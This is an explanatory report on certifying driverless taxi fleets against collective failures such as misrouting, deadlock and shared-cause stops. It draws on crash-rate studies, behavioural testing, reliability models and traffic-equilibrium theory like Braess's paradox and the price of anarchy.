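# Certifying the safety of autonomous vehicle fleets whose collective routing behaviour was not explicitly programmed

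## How a driverless fleet chooses its routes and what a certificate covers

A driverless taxi fleet is a group of vehicles that one operator runs with shared software, maps, dispatch and remote staff. Engineers and regulators have mostly examined such vehicles one at a time, checking whether each car detects pedestrians, keeps to its lane and brakes soon enough. Fleets can also fail in ways that examining one car would not reveal. The cars may crowd into the same street, block one another at a junction, or all stop at once because something they share has broken. An *emergent failure* is a failure of the fleet or the road network that no rule in the software prescribes and that no vehicle shows when it drives alone. Certifying a fleet against such failures requires evidence about the group, and it is far from obvious what evidence would be enough.

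A harmless case from San Francisco shows how this happens. In the summer of 2024, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, rented a parking lot next to some apartment buildings so its cars could wait there between trips. The cars began honking at one another at night. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* dates the start to 28 July, and the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) quotes a neighbour, Randol White, who had heard the honking at all hours for two weeks.

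A safety feature caused the honking. According to the company's statement in CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*, Waymo had recently set its cars to honk when another car reversed too close to them. The feature had worked well on city streets, but Waymo "didn't quite anticipate" how often its cars would set it off in the company's own lots. Cars rarely back towards each other on a street, but they do so constantly in a lot where more than two dozen robotaxis are moving into and out of one another's paths. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions. The rule as Waymo stated it responds to a reversing car and not to a horn, so the reactions presumably spread as cars moved in response to one another. Each car did what its engineers intended and would have passed a test with one robotaxi and one reversing car. NewsNation reported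 that the honking came back after at least two software updates.

Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, call failures of this type systemic. They come from interactions between the parts of a system, and between the system and its surroundings; a faulty component or a software bug may contribute but is not enough to explain them. Burton and colleagues reserve the word "emergence" for behaviour that nobody would predict from knowing the parts and their interactions. The honking in the parking lot does not meet that definition, because an engineer who had pictured the lot at four in the morning could have predicted it. The difference matters for certification because a tester can write a test for a situation that somebody has foreseen. Burton and colleagues use *robustness* for a system's ability to cope with foreseen events and *resilience*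 for its ability to absorb unforeseen ones, which is much harder to test.

### The layers of a fleet

Several layers of software, and one of people, stand between a passenger's request and a turn of the steering wheel.

*Dispatch* is the fleet-level software that assigns trips, waiting places and charging to vehicles. It is typically an optimiser that matches open requests to free cars so as to minimise some total, such as passengers' waiting time or the distance that cars drive empty. It affects traffic more than one might guess. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from the state regulator's data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, and that its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. On those miles, dispatch has sent the car to a pickup, a waiting place or a depot.

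*Routing* is the choice of streets between two points. The textbook method treats the map as a graph, with junctions as nodes and stretches of street as links. Each link has a weight, usually the expected travel time plus penalties for things the operator wants to avoid, such as a left turn across fast traffic. The program then finds the path with the lowest total weight. Routing therefore combines written rules (the penalties), estimates from data (the travel times) and optimisation (the search). Each vehicle can run the calculation for itself, or a central server can run it for all of them. A thousand cars that calculate separately from the same map and travel times will choose the same route for the same trip. A central server could spread them over several streets, but only if someone has given it that goal.

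The *driving policy* decides how a vehicle moves from moment to moment, such as when to pull out, how much room to leave and whether to yield. Engineers used to write much of this as explicit rules, but operators now train more of it from data. Pony AI's *內幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026), the Chinese operator's stock-exchange filing for the third quarter, describes training the software in basic driving skills and then running it repeatedly through varied traffic situations in simulation, where reinforcement learning adjusts its decisions according to their outcomes. The company presents this as a way to overcome the limits of human driving data. A policy trained this way has no line of code that an inspector could read to find out when the car yields. How vehicles running the same policy behave around each other will depend partly on whether the simulated traffic included such vehicles.

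In *remote assistance*, staff answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path without driving it. There are far fewer staff than cars, which works as long as the cars need help at different times. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that he has seen inadequate systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests once they exceed what the staff can handle. He argues that poor queue management can add to the delays that the staff shortage causes.

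All of this depends on maps and software updates. The operator can use them to correct every car overnight, as Waymo tried to do with the horns, but an error would reach every car the same way.

The layers can belong to different companies. WeRide's *內幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026), a filing by another Chinese operator, explains that WeRide supplies the driving technology and remote support abroad, while local partners pay for the fleet and handle other operations. Waymo's services in Austin and Atlanta run through Uber. When a ride-hailing platform matches riders to cars, it handles part of dispatch while another company writes the driving policy, so the certifier has to decide which of the two to question.

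No layer contains an instruction for how the cars should move as a group. Collective behaviour arises when one car's actions become part of another car's input, which happens in three ways. First, cars change travel times by slowing a street that others are about to choose. Second, cars that meet on the road are obstacles to each other. Third, the cars share a service, so a request from one makes the others wait longer.

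### Three kinds of collective failure

*Collective misrouting* happens when many cars take routes that are each reasonable but together overload a street. A Miami Herald article describes a small instance at a residential garage in San Francisco that Waymo also uses. When the robotaxis leave for the day, up to a dozen line up and trap residents' cars inside. When the robotaxis return for charging or cleaning, the rush causes traffic on Mission Street. The evidence is residents' complaints rather than traffic counts, but one would expect this pattern if dispatch gives many cars the same destination at about the same time.

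The extreme form of overload is *gridlock*, in which queues on a road network block the junctions they need to clear, so that flow collapses. A queue grows back from one junction until it covers the previous one, where it stops the cross traffic and causes another queue to grow back in turn. Burton and colleagues give the seemingly spontaneous motorway traffic jam as an example of a tipping point, where a system responds differently to similar input depending on its current state. This makes testing difficult, because a fleet can run without trouble for months on a network that is close to its limit, with little in the record to warn of gridlock.

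*Mutual blocking* can happen with far fewer vehicles. A *deadlock* is a closed chain of vehicles in which each waits for the next to move, and two cars facing each other in a narrow street are enough to form one. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* reports that Waymo cars met in this way. Banafa, a technology expert quoted in the report, thinks the safety systems worked but the cars are weak at dealing with one another. In Banafa's view, people resolve these situations with eye contact and gestures, while automated cars follow rigid rules and each acts alone to stay safe. Rigid rules may not be the whole explanation, since a learned policy could get stuck too. Two copies of one program in mirror-image positions will tend to make the same choice, so both yield or both edge forward.

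Computer scientists distinguish safety, meaning that something bad (here, a collision) never happens, from *liveness*, meaning that something good eventually happens (here, every vehicle makes progress). Two cars that sit facing each other for an hour satisfy safety but not liveness. Smith adds that clearing a jam of several robotaxis may require freeing particular cars before others, or in coordination with them, which is difficult for a system, including its remote staff, that treats each car as independent.

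In a *shared-cause stop*, a single cause stops many cars at once, even if they don't interact. The cause might be a lost data connection, a wrong map or a bad update. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The best-known American example is the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and the company suspended its service.

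One event can involve more than one of these problems. Cars that stop for a shared cause may then block one another, and the traffic behind them may back up into gridlock. Distinguishing the three is still useful because their remedies have little in common. An operator can relieve an overloaded street by sending fewer cars down it, but that doesn't free two cars already blocking each other or help when the network connection fails.

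### Why a jam is a safety matter

For a single vehicle, the idea that a stopped car hurts nobody is close to a design principle. A vehicle that cannot continue its trip seeks a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable, stopped state. How stable it must be, and where the vehicle should stop, is disputed. Smith has argued for years that SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation, should set a minimum requirement for this condition. In his view, a vehicle that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help deserves the label "level 4", meaning that it needs no human driver to fall back on within its intended conditions. One that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably only level 3, meaning that it still relies on a person to take over.

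A car that stops in a live lane creates new risks for other road users and for its own passengers. Drivers behind have to brake for an obstacle they did not expect, which can cause rear-end collisions. During the San Francisco power cut, some drivers had to swerve around robotaxis in the middle of junctions. Passengers may be stuck in a stationary car with traffic on both sides.

The most serious concern is that stopped cars will block ambulances and fire engines. Burton and colleagues point out that ordinary traffic organises itself when a siren approaches, even at complicated junctions. A car waiting for an answer from remote staff does not take part. Fortune (2023) reported that campaigners in San Francisco, who accused robotaxis of blocking buses and emergency vehicles, were encouraging people to disable empty cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. IoT World Today's *Waymo Self-Driving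 Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking* (2024) also mentions criticism of Waymo for congestion and for blocking first responders. These are accusations, so they identify a type of harm but do not show how often it occurs. Smith also worries that a city that relies on automated cars could need them in an evacuation, just when communications are down and retrieval crews have more cars to collect than they can manage.

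### How large the fleets are

Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Ramirez) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and attributes the figures to people familiar with the matter. Waymo did not immediately comment. *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026* (CBT News) describes an expansion to 3,500 cars, which the company announced when it had 1,500.

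Pony AI counted 2,768 robotaxis in its fleet on 30 September 2026 and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year. A month later, WeRide reported more than 2,300, within a total of about 4,100 automated vehicles that also includes buses and street sweepers. Baidu's Apollo Go may well be of similar size, but the quarterly results summarised in *百度Q3財报* (杨, 2026) give the distance driven, about 34 million kilometres in three months, rather than the number of vehicles. *Robotaxi au Texas* (Tesla Mag, 2026) found 1,302 Tesla vehicles and 1,297 Waymo vehicles in Texas's public register on 11 November. Registration only means that the operator may run a car without a driver, so some registered cars may be in storage.

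Cars interact only with the cars near them, so local density is a better measure for studying jams than national totals. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates by city: more than 1,200 Waymo cars in about 860 square kilometres around San Francisco, more than 900 in about 310 in Los Angeles, and more than 500 in about 900 in Phoenix. That is roughly 1.4, 2.9 and 0.6 cars per square kilometre. The car counts are all lower bounds, so the ratios are rough, but the fivefold difference between Los Angeles and Phoenix is probably real. Waymo could also grow fivefold without raising its density by opening in new cities. If it adds the cars where it already operates, a year of smooth running at the old density will be much weaker evidence of how the fleet will behave at the new one.

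### What "certify" means

People use the word for at least four procedures, which differ in who decides and in what they examine.

| Procedure | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | A public authority examines a vehicle design before the maker may sell it | One design, and every car that conforms to it |
| Self-certification | The manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the legal standards; the authority can investigate later and demand a recall | One design, as far as the written standards reach |
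| Operating permit | A transport authority lets a company run a service, often within a stated area and stated hours | A company's service in a place |
| Independent assessment | An outside body reviews the operator's evidence and gives an opinion | Whatever the terms of the review include |

Type approval and self-certification apply to the vehicle, so the number of identical cars on the road has little effect on them. The operating permit comes closest to covering a fleet, because the authority can attach conditions to the service and withdraw the permit. An independent assessment could cover dispatch, remote staffing and the rest of the operation if someone asks for it.

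Approving a vehicle separately from its surroundings can leave gaps that no one is responsible for. Burton and colleagues found one when they compared the rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane while the driver does something else, with those for Britain's smart motorways, where a red X above a lane tells traffic to leave it. As they read it in 2021, the lane-keeping regulation neither addressed these signs nor required the car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore comply with the regulation and still wrongly stay in a closed lane, and it would be unclear who was liable.

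Regulators of automated cars also use the terms *operational design domain* (ODD) and *safety case*. The ODD is the set of conditions, such as places, roads, weather and hours, under which the developer intends the system to work. These conditions don't usually include how many cars from the same fleet are nearby, although an operator could add that. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with tests, analyses or operating records. This structure is more flexible than a checklist, but it also allows a safety case to cover every car thoroughly and leave out the fleet as a whole, if nobody included the fleet in the main claim.

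The claims also have to cover the organisation. Burton and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software suppressed emergency braking because its design relied on an attentive operator to step in, and the operator was looking at her phone. Official investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also listed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and the state's ineffective oversight of testing. Testing the braking software alone would not have shown whether the operator was watching the road.

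## What tests of a single vehicle show and what they leave out

Most published evidence about driverless cars concerns collisions. Some researchers count crashes on public roads and compare them with human drivers' crashes. Others put one car through staged or simulated traffic and see whether it hits anything. Both methods have produced results that a certifier should take seriously, but neither shows much about how a fleet fails.

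### Crash rates against human drivers

Calculating a crash rate requires a count of crashes and a count of miles. American operators must report their crashes to the federal regulator but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a rate for any other company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers the other companies by comparing the mix of crash types, which does not show how often crashes happen.

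*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, is the institute's own study and is independent of Waymo. The researchers had to allow for differences in how companies and people report crashes. Until 2025 companies had to report almost any contact, and one report concerned a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. People leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records to 736 real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no driver. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, the study period, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06. The method relies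 on judgement, though the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raises the cars' crash rate.

Waymo's own researchers have published larger comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, extends the comparison to 127 million miles and corrects for when and where the cars drive. Robotaxis operate late at night and in dense districts, when and where people crash more. Human drivers at those times and places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver, so a comparison with the average understates Waymo's advantage.

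| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crash that a person would report to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crash with non-fatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Crash with any injury | 82% | 77–88% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Crash in which an airbag deploys | 86% | 80–93% |
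| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Crash with serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78–100% |

The confidence interval is the range of reductions consistent with the data, and none of them is close to zero. Waymo has since published figures through June 2026, covering about 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had. That is 55 fewer crashes, or about 3 instead of about 58.

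This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less per mile than people do in the cities where Waymo has driven most. Teoh and colleagues warn against extending it to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to drive. The reduction already varies between cities, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes. Part of the drop in injuries occurred because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the study's crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

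The cars in these studies were operating as fleets, so the counts include any crashes that their interactions caused. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes in 2023 between cars belonging to Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. But the federal data consist of crash reports, so they leave out incidents such as a robotaxi blocking a junction for half an hour without a crash.

The closest proxy for awkward stopping is how often other drivers rear-end a Waymo car. That rate was 40% lower than for human-driven cars, but the confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so it is unclear whether Waymo does better on this measure.

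### Behavioural tests before deployment

Engineers have no crash records until the cars are on the road, so before then they rely on design standards and tests. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes the two main standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in components. ISO 21448 deals with cars whose parts all work but whose sensors or software are not good enough for some situation, including situations that nobody has yet identified. Under ISO 21448, the developer has to argue that few such situations remain, but the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit. Burton and McDermid want safety work to cover systemic failures as well, including those that involve operators and regulators.

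*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-part assessment in which an outside body tests how a car behaves in traffic without looking at its software.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as turning left across oncoming traffic or responding when another car cuts in. To test responses to cut-ins, the testers took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and graded possible cases by how hard the automated car would have to brake. They excluded cases that were trivial or that the car could not survive, and sampled the risky ones most densely. The car faces each case three times and fails if it collides even once.

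The Driving Intelligence Test estimates the car's crash rate by running it on whole trips through simulated traffic. Because dangerous moments are rare, the simulator makes them more common and the testers scale the results back down, a technique called importance sampling. If a driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities on real roads but once in 10 in the simulator, each resulting crash counts as one thousandth of a crash. In general, if an episode of traffic *x* has probability P(*x*) on real roads and *q*(*x*) in the simulator, the testers multiply its outcome by P(*x*)/*q*(*x*) and average over all episodes. The estimate is unbiased if the model of real traffic is right.

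*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. Over about 3,500 simulated laps, it crashed 3 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. A Tesla Model 3 passed all ten cases it was given on a real track, but these covered only two of the skills. Autoware is a research platform, so its poor results don't indicate how commercial robotaxis would perform. They do show that the method can find serious faults in software without the testers seeing its code.

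Some of those faults made the car stop. In one roundabout, the Autoware car replanned its route after another vehicle edged into its path, and then stayed stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which the testers would have been unlikely to specify in advance. The developers fixed this fault after the team reported it. At a junction, the car stopped on a green light and blocked the traffic behind it because it predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would drive straight through.

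The assessment therefore detects some of the behaviour that could start a jam, but it is not designed to detect the jam itself. Only one car runs the software under test, and the team modelled the rest of the traffic on human drivers. Five Autoware cars in that roundabout might get stuck far more often than one, or hardly ever, and we can't tell which from the results for one car.

At each critical moment, the simulator creates danger by picking the surrounding vehicle most likely to cause a crash and altering its behaviour. It ranks possible moves by multiplying how often people make them by how likely they are to end in a crash. A move that leads to a jam without any risk of collision scores zero, so this ranking does not make it more common. Testers could replace the crash in the formula with a long stoppage and add copies of the tested car to the traffic, but that would be a new test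 needing its own validation. Liu and colleagues exclude congestion from their scope, though they mention reports of Cruise cars blocking intersections in San Francisco and call for separate methods to assess such effects.

### Counting outages instead of cars

Kalra and Paddock asked in *Driving to safety* (2016) how many miles an automated vehicle would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. Liu and colleagues cite the paper to argue that plain road testing takes impractically long. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−λ*m*). To claim with 95% confidence that a car's rate is below λ, this probability must be no more than 5%, so *m* must be at least about 3/λ.

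Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. A car would therefore need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to support the claim that it is no worse than human drivers. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 215 million miles. The 50 million Waymo miles in the study included no fatal crash, but average human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of matching that record.

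Waymo's total mileage has now passed both thresholds, but its software changed over that time, so the miles weren't all driven by the same version. Mileage is a reasonable measure of evidence about crashes because most crashes happen to one car at a time, for reasons particular to that moment. Ten million miles driven by a thousand cars therefore provide roughly as much information as ten million driven by one.

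In a citywide power cut, all the operator's cars meet dark traffic lights within minutes of each other, and they share the same software, maps and remote staff. If the software handles dark lights badly, it will do so in hundreds of cars. For the same reason, a thousand cars getting through one power cut is closer to one success than to a thousand.

Suppose a fleet has been through three outages without a failure, and let *p* be the probability that it fails in any one outage. The probability of three successes is (1 − *p*)³, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63. A clean record over three outages is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability as high as 63%. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 29 clean outages, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Few cities will have that many outages before the operator replaces the software. Even these figures are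 optimistic, because they treat the outages as identical trials, and a short outage at dawn does not test the fleet in the same way as a long one in the evening rush.

In practice, the outcomes of cars in the same outage are partly correlated. Their *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would provide the same amount of information. For *n* cars whose outcomes have correlation ρ, it is roughly *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). This means 1,000 cars count as 1,000 observations when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1. At a correlation of only 0.1, both 1,000 and 10,000 cars count as about ten, so an operator cannot make up for a shortage of outages by putting more cars through each one.

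### Failures that cars share

Reliability engineers often represent shared causes of failure with the *beta-factor model*. It divides a unit's failure rate, λ, into (1 − β)λ for failures that affect that unit alone and βλ for failures that affect every unit at once. The model is usually applied to backup equipment, where a second pump is little help against a flood that stops both.

In an invented example, each car in a fleet of 1,000 is immobilised once in 10,000 hours on average, and 10% of those stops have shared causes that immobilise every car at once. The whole fleet then stops at a rate of 0.1 × 1/10,000 per hour, or once in 100,000 hours, which is about 11 years. With twenty such fleets in twenty cities, all independent, a whole-fleet stop would happen somewhere every 5,000 hours on average, or about every seven months. A national regulator would regularly see an event that people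 in any one city would consider a freak occurrence.

If all the stops were independent, one car in the fleet would stop every ten hours on average, and ten or more would stop within the same hour less than once in four trillion years. Both calculations use the same failure rate for each car and differ only in what they assume about shared causes.

An assessor who tests cars one at a time cannot measure β. A car stops once in 10,000 hours whether shared causes account for a tenth of its stops or none, and its own log looks much the same in either case. Comparing the logs of many cars helps only if a shared stop has occurred. The imaginary fleet has a 92% chance of having no shared stop in a given year, and an analyst who studied such a year would estimate β as zero. To estimate β better, engineers have to list what the cars share, such as a mobile network or a map server, and work out how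 often each item could fail and how many cars that failure would stop.

The model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause stops every car, whereas a local power cut affects only the cars near the traffic lights that lose power. It also assumes a constant rate, although the risk probably jumps after a software update. If the twenty fleets received the same update, they would not be independent, and a bad update could stop them all at once. Such stoppages would be less frequent but much larger.

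### Properties that hold for each car but not for the fleet

Suppose an assessor could prove that a car never causes a collision, whatever the vehicles around it do. A thousand such cars would cause no collisions either, because the proof for each one covers anything the other 999 might do. Engineers say a property *composes* when it holds for the whole system whenever it holds for every part.

Proofs usually need assumptions, for example that the car in front will not brake harder than some limit. The reasoning can still work if every car in the fleet respects that limit. If nothing has gone wrong so far, every car's assumptions have held, so each car keeps its guarantee for the next moment, and the same argument applies to the moment after that. Human drivers and cars from other fleets must also respect the limit, which is harder to ensure.

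Guarantees about individual cars cannot be combined in this way to prove that every car makes progress. No design can guarantee that a car will move whatever the others do, since one of them may be blocking its path. At most, it can guarantee that the car will move once the way is clear. Two deadlocked cars can both meet that guarantee forever without moving. Checking their behaviour step by step doesn't help, because each car is required to move only after the other has moved. A proof of progress therefore has to model several cars together, including their rules for who goes first.

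Results from testing one car tend not to hold for a fleet when they depend on something the cars share. A car tested alone does not compete with others for quick answers from remote staff or for fast routes.

Even the claim about collisions is limited, because its definition of causing a crash applies only to single cars. If a row of stopped robotaxis makes two human drivers swerve into each other, an assessor could say that none of the robotaxis caused the crash. The single-car definition doesn't cover whether the fleet as a whole caused it.

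### Whether crashes matter more than jams

Jams delay people, but crashes kill and injure them, so one could reply that a fleet that crashes much less than human drivers deserves some patience when it blocks a street. When its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said after the IIHS study that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident, according to Smart Cities Dive.

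The arithmetic supports this reply. One crash avoided every eight days is about 46 a year. If the whole fleet stopped once in 11 years, as in the invented example, that stop would have to cause about 500 serious-injury crashes, or comparable harm, to cancel the benefit. If the fleet stopped every month, each stop would have to cause about four. The complaints from San Francisco about blocked buses and fire engines describe far less harm than that.

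Teoh and colleagues also worry that robotaxis could reduce or reverse the benefit by adding traffic. A reversal looks unlikely on these figures. If robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increased.

So the reply is a good reason to keep fleets like Waymo's running, but a much weaker reason to leave collective failures out of a certificate. An operator can hire more remote staff or limit the number of cars in a district without making any car more likely to crash, so a regulator can ask for such measures as well as a low crash rate. The comparison is also incomplete. Crash databases do not record the harm to a patient when robotaxis delay an ambulance, so nobody can subtract it from the benefit of fewer crashes. Teoh and colleagues themselves say that a lower crash rate than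 human drivers' does not make a deployment "safe".

The balance could also change as fleets grow. If the crash rate per mile stays the same, the number of crashes prevented rises in proportion to the miles driven. The harm from jams can rise faster than that where streets are nearly full. How much faster depends on how the cars choose their routes and how much spare capacity the streets have.

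## Mathematical models of route choice and gridlock

Traffic theorists modelled route choice and spare capacity long before driverless fleets existed. Their models represent a car only by the route it takes or the stretch of road it fills, so a reader can check most of them by hand. The results are certain as long as the assumptions hold, but some assumptions that suit millions of independent drivers quite well are a poor fit for a fleet.

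### Equilibrium and optimum

In 1952 John Glen Wardrop distinguished two ways for traffic to spread over a network. In a *user equilibrium*, every route in use between two places takes the same time and no unused route is quicker, so no driver can gain by switching. In a *system optimum*, drivers' total travel time is as low as possible. The two usually differ, because a driver who joins a busy road slows everyone else on it and has no reason to consider that delay.

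Suppose 1,000 cars travel between two places. A ring road always takes 20 minutes. A direct road takes *x*/50 minutes when *x* cars use it. The direct road is never slower than the ring road, so all 1,000 drivers choose it, and each takes 20 minutes. If 500 took the ring road instead, their trips would still take 20 minutes, but the other 500 would take only 10, and the average would fall to 15. To find this optimum, a planner compares how much one more car adds to the total travel time on each road. If a road takes *t*(*x*) minutes, one more car adds *t*(*x*) for itself and *x* · *t*′(*x*) for the others. On the direct road that comes to *x*/25, which equals the ring road's 20 minutes when *x* is 500.

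Dietrich Braess, a German mathematician, showed in 1968 that adding a road can make every trip take longer. In the usual example, 4,000 cars drive from Start to End through either A or B. The stretches from Start to A and from B to End each take T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on that stretch. The stretches from A to End and from Start to B each take 45 minutes regardless of traffic. Half the cars take each route, so every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

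The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. Driving from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes, even if every car does it, which is less than the 45 minutes from Start to B. From A, taking the link and then driving from B to End also takes at most 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 minutes straight to End. All 4,000 drivers therefore take the link, and the trip now lasts 80 minutes. A driver who went back to either old route would need 85.

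The link can reduce the average journey time slightly, to 64.7 minutes, if traffic is distributed at the system optimum. In that case, 500 cars use the link and take 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 take 67.5 minutes. But each of the 3,500 drivers could save time by switching to the link, so selfish drivers would not keep to this arrangement.

The harm also depends on the amount of traffic. With 1,000 cars, the link cuts the trip from 50 minutes to 20. It lengthens trips only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 cars. A pilot test with a small fleet could therefore show a large improvement from a routing change that would slow everyone at full scale.

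A fleet in which each car calculates its own fastest route behaves just as the drivers in Braess's model do. The model fits less well when a central server chooses routes for many cars, because the server can account for the delays its cars cause one another.

### How much selfish routing can cost

The *price of anarchy* is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the total at the optimum. It is 20/15, or 4/3, in the ring-road example and about 1.24 in Braess's network. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it is at most 4/3 on any network where the delay on each road is *affine*, meaning a constant plus an amount proportional to the traffic.

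The proof also holds only if each driver controls a negligible share of the traffic, every vehicle slows a road equally, and the drivers have settled into equilibrium. *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2017) notes that delays must also be *separable*, meaning that traffic on one road does not affect delays on another. A queue that backs up into the next street violates this condition, whether the drivers are human or automated.

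*Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) used a more realistic delay formula from a 1964 manual of the American Bureau of Public Roads. With the formula's typical settings, a road takes 1.15 times as long to travel at capacity as when empty, and 3.4 times as long at twice capacity. When delay grows with the *d*th power of traffic, the bound for ordinary traffic is 1/(1 − ξ), where ξ = *d*(*d* + 1)^(−(*d* + 1)/*d*). This gives the familiar 4/3 for *d* = 1 and about 2.15 for the fourth power in the manual's formula.

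The larger change came from mixing human-driven and automated cars. Automated cars might follow one another more closely and so take up less road. Lazar and colleagues showed that the price of anarchy then has no upper limit in general. In a version of their example with round numbers, 100 human-driven and 900 automated cars choose between two roads. The first always takes 10 minutes. The second takes one minute for every ten human-driven cars on it, and automated cars add nothing. If everyone uses the second road, each trip takes 10 minutes, nobody saves time by switching, and the total travel time is 10,000 minutes. If the human drivers all use the first road instead, they still need 10 minutes each, but the automated cars need none, and the total is 1,000 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 10, and other numbers can make it arbitrarily large. Cars that take up no room are unrealistic,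 but Lazar and colleagues also give examples in which both types add to congestion and the ratio is still unbounded.

Lazar and colleagues recovered a bound on the price of anarchy by limiting how different the vehicles can be. Their *degree of asymmetry*, *k*, is the largest ratio, on any road, of the space one type of car uses to the space the other uses. For affine delays, the price of anarchy is at most the smaller of 4/(4 − *k*) and 4*k*/3, and only the second applies once *k* reaches 4. When *k* is 1, both give 4/3. When *k* is 2, the bound is 2, and a two-road network reaches it. Human-driven cars take twice as much space as automated ones on one road and half as much on the other. If each type is on the road where it takes more space, both roads are equally slow and nobody has a reason to switch, although swapping the two groups would halve every travel time. Lazar and colleagues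 consider values of *k* between 1 and 4 realistic, and at 4 the bound is about 5.3.

These worst cases show that the 4/3 guarantee no longer holds once the cars differ, but they don't predict that robotaxis will make traffic five times slower. The model also assumes that automated cars are scattered at random through the traffic, whereas a fleet bunches around depots and busy pickup points.

### Many cars following the same data

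The results so far concern traffic that has settled into equilibrium, but cars that share a travel-time feed may never settle. Suppose that every 15 minutes 1,000 cars set out and choose between two routes, each of which takes 10 + *x*/100 minutes when *x* cars use it. An even split gives 15 minutes, but the feed reports the times from the previous wave. If the northern route was faster then, all 1,000 cars take it and need 20 minutes, while the empty southern route would have taken 10. The feed then shows the southern route as faster, so the next wave all takes it and also needs 20 minutes. The waves continue to alternate indefinitely, although every car follows the latest data it has.

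The loss from herding happens to be a third again here, but the price of anarchy does not limit it. If the routes had no fixed part and each took *x*/100 minutes, an even split would be both the equilibrium and the optimum, so selfish drivers at equilibrium would lose nothing. Herding would still double the trip from 5 minutes to 10.

The loss is much smaller when only some cars herd. In the original example, if 200 of the 1,000 cars follow the feed and the rest split evenly, the routes take 16 and 14 minutes, and the average over all cars rises by only 0.2 minutes. With 400 herding cars it rises by 0.8 minutes, and with all 1,000 by 5. Doubling the number of herding cars quadruples the average delay they add, so a small fleet could herd for years without anyone noticing in the traffic figures.

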